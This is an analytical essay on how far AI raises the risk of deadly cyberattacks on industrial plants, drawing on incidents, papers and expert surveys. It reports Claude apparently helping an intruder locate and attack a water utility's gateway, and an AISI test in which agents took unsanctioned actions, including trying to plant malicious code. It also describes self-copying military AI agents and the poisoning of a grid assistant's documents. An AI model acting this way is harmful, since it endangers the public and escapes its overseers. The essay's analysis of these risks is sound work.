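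AI makes less difference to attacks that already needed little skill. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group that has reached exposed PLCs in water and energy systems since at least March without exploiting any flaw. The group, which American agencies believe has links to Iran, also changed the readings that operators saw. The summer's attacks still had limited effects. AI has made it easier to access and control equipment, but access and control are only the first two of the six conditions for a mass-casualty attack.

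### Process comprehension

Two attacks on Israeli targets show how much an attacker's knowledge of the industrial process matters. In one, an intruder tampered with a food producer's refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The attacker must have known something about refrigeration, or been very lucky. In the other, somebody wrote malware called ZionSiphon to attack water treatment and desalination plants, apparently in part by raising chlorine levels. But an error makes the malware delete itself, and its developers never properly wrote the code for changing chlorine levels. Bad programming therefore contributed to ZionSiphon's failure, and Help Net Security exaggerates when it attributes the whole difference between the two attacks to knowledge of the process.

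The main sign that AI could supply such knowledge comes from an intrusion in Monterrey, one of the Mexican intrusions that Dragos investigated. The intruder was looking for data to steal until Claude identified a gateway to the water utility's industrial systems as a valuable target. The intruder then told Claude to attack it, but Claude failed to guess the passwords because the utility had chosen them well.

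Claude told the intruder where the industrial equipment was, which is useful, but not how to make a waterworks dangerous. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in seeing this as AI providing exactly the knowledge that has kept such attacks rare. The Booz Allen test has the same limitation. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models coped with unfamiliar industrial systems, but moving a robot arm takes little knowledge of chemistry or pressure.

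AI would probably help with the rest. Green and colleagues found that attackers have to piece together how a process behaves from many sources. Language models are good at comparing large numbers of documents, so they might do this in days, when it used to take a team months. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Alspach that AI can provide knowledge that hackers might once have had to learn from an engineer familiar with the system. Textbooks cover general engineering, but a particular plant's layout and settings are mostly in its own files, which attackers still have to steal.

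Attackers who experiment on a plant itself risk being discovered. Cary and Cebul mention a report that defenders discovered a version of the spying malware Havex in 2014 after it accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown. Cary and Cebul also describe how attackers might train a model on a plant's stored sensor readings and try out an attack on the model first. This would probably work best for small changes, because a plant's records are mostly of normal operation and a model trained on them could be unreliable about what happens just before a tank bursts.

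AI is probably least useful to governments that already employ engineers. Researchers recently uncovered fast16, sabotage software with core components dating from 2005. It secretly corrupted the results of engineering simulations, and some of it worked only on calculations typical of nuclear weapons research, so its makers must have understood the subject. A group of good hackers with no engineers has much more to gain.

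In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Dragos says that several of the groups it follows have begun to map control loops and learn how to disrupt physical processes. Dragos says this removes "the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences. That may be true for attackers who want to stop a pump, but those targeting a chemical plant would still face its mechanical safeguards.

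### Attacking many sites at once

Two factories that make the same product for the same company can have very different control systems, which Cary and Cebul call a natural barrier to repeating an attack. The equipment varies less. They cite an estimate that ten suppliers had 67% of the world market for factory automation in 2019. An attacker who can get into one supplier's PLCs could therefore reuse part of the work elsewhere, but would have to adapt the rest to each site.

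AI could do much of that adapting. Wieczorek argues that hackers used to avoid writing code that would work against only one target, but that such code now takes so little effort to write that they can use it once and discard it. The malware that blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016 did something similar with simpler automation, guessing the names of devices that its makers had not identified in advance. An AI agent could handle far more variation, although there is no public case of one doing so across many plants.

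The attacks on water systems and supermarkets in 2026 reached many sites because the sites had similar equipment with similar weaknesses. To make 100 different chemical plants dangerous, an attacker would need to understand 100 processes and stay hidden at every plant. If each intrusion had a 95% chance of going unnoticed, the chance of all 100 going unnoticed would be less than 1%. Faster attacks would improve those odds by leaving less time for discovery, and an attacker noticed at one plant could still strike the others immediately. A mass-casualty attack might also need only one plant.

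### Speed, control and retaliation

Maschmeyer argued that hackers who want more speed, intensity or control usually have to accept less of the other two. Of the three, AI most clearly increases speed, as Booz Allen's test showed. It may also let attackers prepare slowly at many sites without hiring more people. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can explore a network and analyze a lot of data without necessarily setting off alerts.

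Attackers could have less control if they let an AI agent make decisions faster than they can check them, because they may not know what it will hit. A government trying to avoid killing its own allies would care more about losing control than a terrorist group would, so AI may weaken this barrier most for the least careful attackers. The evidence is thin, because laboratory tests measure speed over hours and Maschmeyer was writing about campaigns that lasted months or years.

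The effect on fear of retaliation is less predictable. AI might make the culprit harder to identify. FireEye linked Triton to a Moscow institute partly through an unusual nickname in one of the hackers' tools, and code written by AI might contain fewer personal traces. If dozens of groups had the necessary skill, investigators could no longer narrow the list of suspects by asking who was capable of the attack. On the other hand, an AI company may have records of what an attacker asked its model to do, unless the attacker ran a downloaded model instead.

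### Relief valves and the limits of the site

AI can't reach a mechanical relief valve through a network, however capable it is. An attacker could still look for a plant where the valve is missing or too small for the reaction. AI might make that search easier, but no one has published a test of whether it can. AI also can't help an attacker hurt more than 50 people at a site that doesn't hold enough energy or toxic material to do so.

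Owners could weaken this barrier themselves. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns that AI inside a plant brings significant risks, including bypassed safety processes. A company might save money by replacing a simple mechanical cutoff, which no hacker can reach, with an AI system, but a hacker might be able to reach the new safeguard.

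### What if there were 100 times as many attempts?

Even if AI left the last barriers in place, more attackers would test them. Suppose one in 10,000 attempts to cause a mass-casualty disaster succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. The chance of a disaster in a given year would then rise from about 0.1% with ten attempts to about 9.5% with 1,000, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

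The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, because hardly anyone is known to have tried. The result also depends heavily on the other assumptions.

| Assumption about the 1,000 attempts | Chance of a disaster per year, up from 0.1% |
|---|---|
| All are independent and equally dangerous | 9.5% |
| All depend on the same weakness | 1% |
| Only 50 of the extra 990 have any chance | 0.6% |
| All are independent, and AI makes each ten times as likely to succeed | 63% |

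The second row shows what happens if every attacker uses the same technique, which has a 1% chance of working against the safety systems in use. One attempt in 100 succeeds if it works, and none do otherwise. The average success rate is still one in 10,000, but the chance of at least one disaster can't rise above 1% however many people try. If the technique does work, though, 1,000 attempts would cause about ten disasters. AI could create this situation if many attackers got the same advice from a few models.

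The third row is probably closer to what happens when an activity becomes easy. Most newcomers would attack whatever they could reach, including bakeries and car parks, where a mass-casualty disaster is impossible.

The expected number of disasters also depends on what counts as an attempt. Between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses, according to Help Net Security. Only one machine tried to change anything. If every request counted as an attempt with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, we would expect more than 20 disasters in those three months.

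The example can also understate the risk, as the last row shows. If AI made attackers both more numerous and more competent, the two effects would multiply.

### AI and motive

Governments and criminals have had reasons not to kill many people with a cyberattack. Those reasons would be a strong protection if only governments and criminals were capable of such an attack, but AI could make other people capable too. Samuel Linares of Accenture told Alspach that someone who "doesn't know anything about OT" could use the new models to do very dangerous things. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, had plenty of money and wanted to kill, and a similar group today could get much more help with hacking than Aum could then.

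The old comparison with bombs still applies, because AI makes hacking cheaper without making truck bombs more expensive or less reliable. A terrorist group would have to believe that its hacking could cause an explosion or a poisoning, and so far AI has helped most with the earlier steps. ZionSiphon suggests that some people already want to cause physical harm but can't, and extra skill is most dangerous in that situation. But whoever wrote it left the most harmful part unwritten, so it is weak evidence of a serious plan to kill anyone.

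An AI system might also attack without anyone intending it to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in July in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in ten of 122 runs. These actions included an attempt to slip malicious code into public software. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it found no resulting harm.

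The agents were trying to solve the puzzle AISI had set, not to hurt anyone, and some went outside the puzzle to solve it. An agent that mistook a real waterworks for part of an exercise could similarly switch off a pump. It would be much less likely to cause mass deaths by mistake, because that usually takes a series of specific steps to get past several safeguards. This reasoning wouldn't apply to an AI system that was trying to kill people, but the incident is not evidence of one.

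### Do the AI catastrophe scenarios explain how people die?

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, present the most developed argument that AI cyberattacks could be catastrophic. A MAICA is an AI agent that plans and carries out military cyber operations by itself. They acknowledge that there is no public evidence of anyone deploying one, but they think governments will build them, partly to threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water and partly as a "dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the government or cut it off.

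The main concern in "Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure" is losing control of such an agent. Unlike a rogue drone, which runs out of fuel, a MAICA could copy itself, spread its parts over many computers in different countries and replace any that defenders removed. Defenders could not be sure they had found them all.

Dubber and Lazar reject the objection that autonomous AI is too fragile to work in the real world. They argue that cyberspace is easier for it to deal with than a battlefield, because network traffic follows precise rules. They also argue that defenders might not notice such large programs moving around, since thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without prompt detection. They doubt that a treaty could prevent military AI cyber agents (MAICAs), because governments can't easily verify what software other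 countries have and leaked code spreads quickly.

The reply about fragility works for networks but not for plants. A data packet has a label identifying what it is, but nothing in a network message shows how close a reactor is to exploding. Dubber and Lazar divide an attack into the seven stages of a general hacking model and leave out the second half of an industrial attack, in which the attackers design and test something for one particular plant. Their only worked example is an agent that deletes a country's voter rolls shortly before an election.

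The paper mentions "mass civilian deaths" as something governments threaten, but does not explain how the deaths would happen. The most likely cause is a long blackout. If the whole United States lost power and people died at the rate seen in New York during the 2003 blackout, about 3,700 people would die in the first day or so. But the paper cites the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, as at the lower end of what counts as a catastrophic risk. At the New York rate, the blackout would have to last about two months to kill that many. That many could die sooner if food, clean water and medicine ran out, but a scenario would need to explain why nobody could restore them.

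*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) tries to provide the missing steps between AI and disaster for six kinds of risk, but assigns no probabilities. For biological and similar weapons, the path ends in "mass injury and loss of lives". For cyberattacks, it ends in compromised infrastructure, disrupted supply chains and international conflict. Chin acknowledges that the path from cyberattacks to harm is less direct because it depends on the target. The historical example is Stuxnet, which isn't known to have hurt anyone.

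*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario with more engineering detail. An electricity company uses an AI assistant to help diagnose problems, and an attacker corrupts the documents the assistant relies on. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. This puts stress on neighboring parts of the grid, and other systems reuse the same false information. The scenario is plausible and requires no malware in the grid's controls, but it also ends before anyone is hurt.

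These gaps don't make the scenarios wrong, since infrastructure failures can kill people, as blackouts have. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that AI could deprive people of control over things they need, such as food supplies, through disruption alone. But they concede that it is often unclear how losing control of AI systems would concretely lead to that. This research gives good reasons to expect disruption, but very little evidence on how AI could go on to cause mass deaths through industrial controls.

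### What do experts expect?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 AI experts estimated, on average, a 21% chance of catastrophe from "weapons and cyberattacks" by 2030 if nobody took new measures to prevent it. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. A different sample of experts could plausibly have given an average anywhere from 15% to 27.5%. The average fell to 12% when the experts assumed practical and affordable precautions.

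This estimate covers more than the chance that hackers will blow up a plant, because the category also includes biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. The blackout in the Lloyd's scenario would qualify on financial losses alone. An explosion that killed 60 refinery workers would count as a mass-casualty attack in this report but would be two levels below "catastrophic" on the survey's scale.

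One expert justified concern by saying that cyberattacks would be "a permanent fixture", which is a reason to expect many attacks but not a million deaths. The panel also gave each of the 24 risks in the survey at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with precautions, perhaps because some experts were reluctant to use very small numbers. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

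Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower numbers than the survey's 21%, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the tournaments asked about far deadlier events, such as one that kills 800 million people. The survey took place in late 2025, before an AI model had completed AISI's simulated industrial attack, so the same experts might give a higher figure today. Neither the survey nor the tournaments forecast deaths from attacks on industrial controls.

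### AI for defenders

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and it may be especially useful for rare equipment. Wieczorek told Alspach that there might be only 12 copies of some system in the world, too few for a security company to develop protection for it, but that AI agents could now make that protection affordable. If so, AI helps both attackers and defenders by making a single unusual target worth the effort.

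Defenders then have to repair what they find, which takes much longer in a plant than in an office because updates often have to wait for a planned shutdown and old equipment stays in use for years. Sabin notes that even testing or upgrading these systems can interrupt a service people depend on. Thapa and colleagues found that research on AI security often assumes engineers can test a system offline and see how it works, but plant operators often have equipment that has to keep running, little time for tests and software that only the vendor understands.

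AI that responds to attacks automatically has the same problem. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experimental agent that learned from 14 days of network traffic. It uses six counts of data packets to decide whether to reboot a live industrial process. A fast reboot might remove an intruder, but a mistaken one would cause the disruption an attacker wants. Cary and Cebul warned that attackers could also deliberately set off false alarms until operators ignored real ones.

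Some of the best defenses work even if attackers find flaws before defenders do. Good passwords stopped the attack in Monterrey even though the intruder had AI. Dubber and Lazar want governments to limit the spread of AI cyberweapons and to develop new tools for detecting and disabling them. They also recommend old precautions, such as dividing networks into separate parts, keeping manual controls and installing safeguards that contain no computer. They say owners have often neglected these precautions because of cost, complexity or overconfidence in their digital defenses.

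The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic cybersecurity measures during the Biden administration, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court, Axios reports. By October 2026 the White House, AI companies and security organizations had started programs to help utilities with costs and expertise. Such help could quickly give a small utility a list of its weaknesses, but someone would still have to visit the pumping stations and replace the old controllers.
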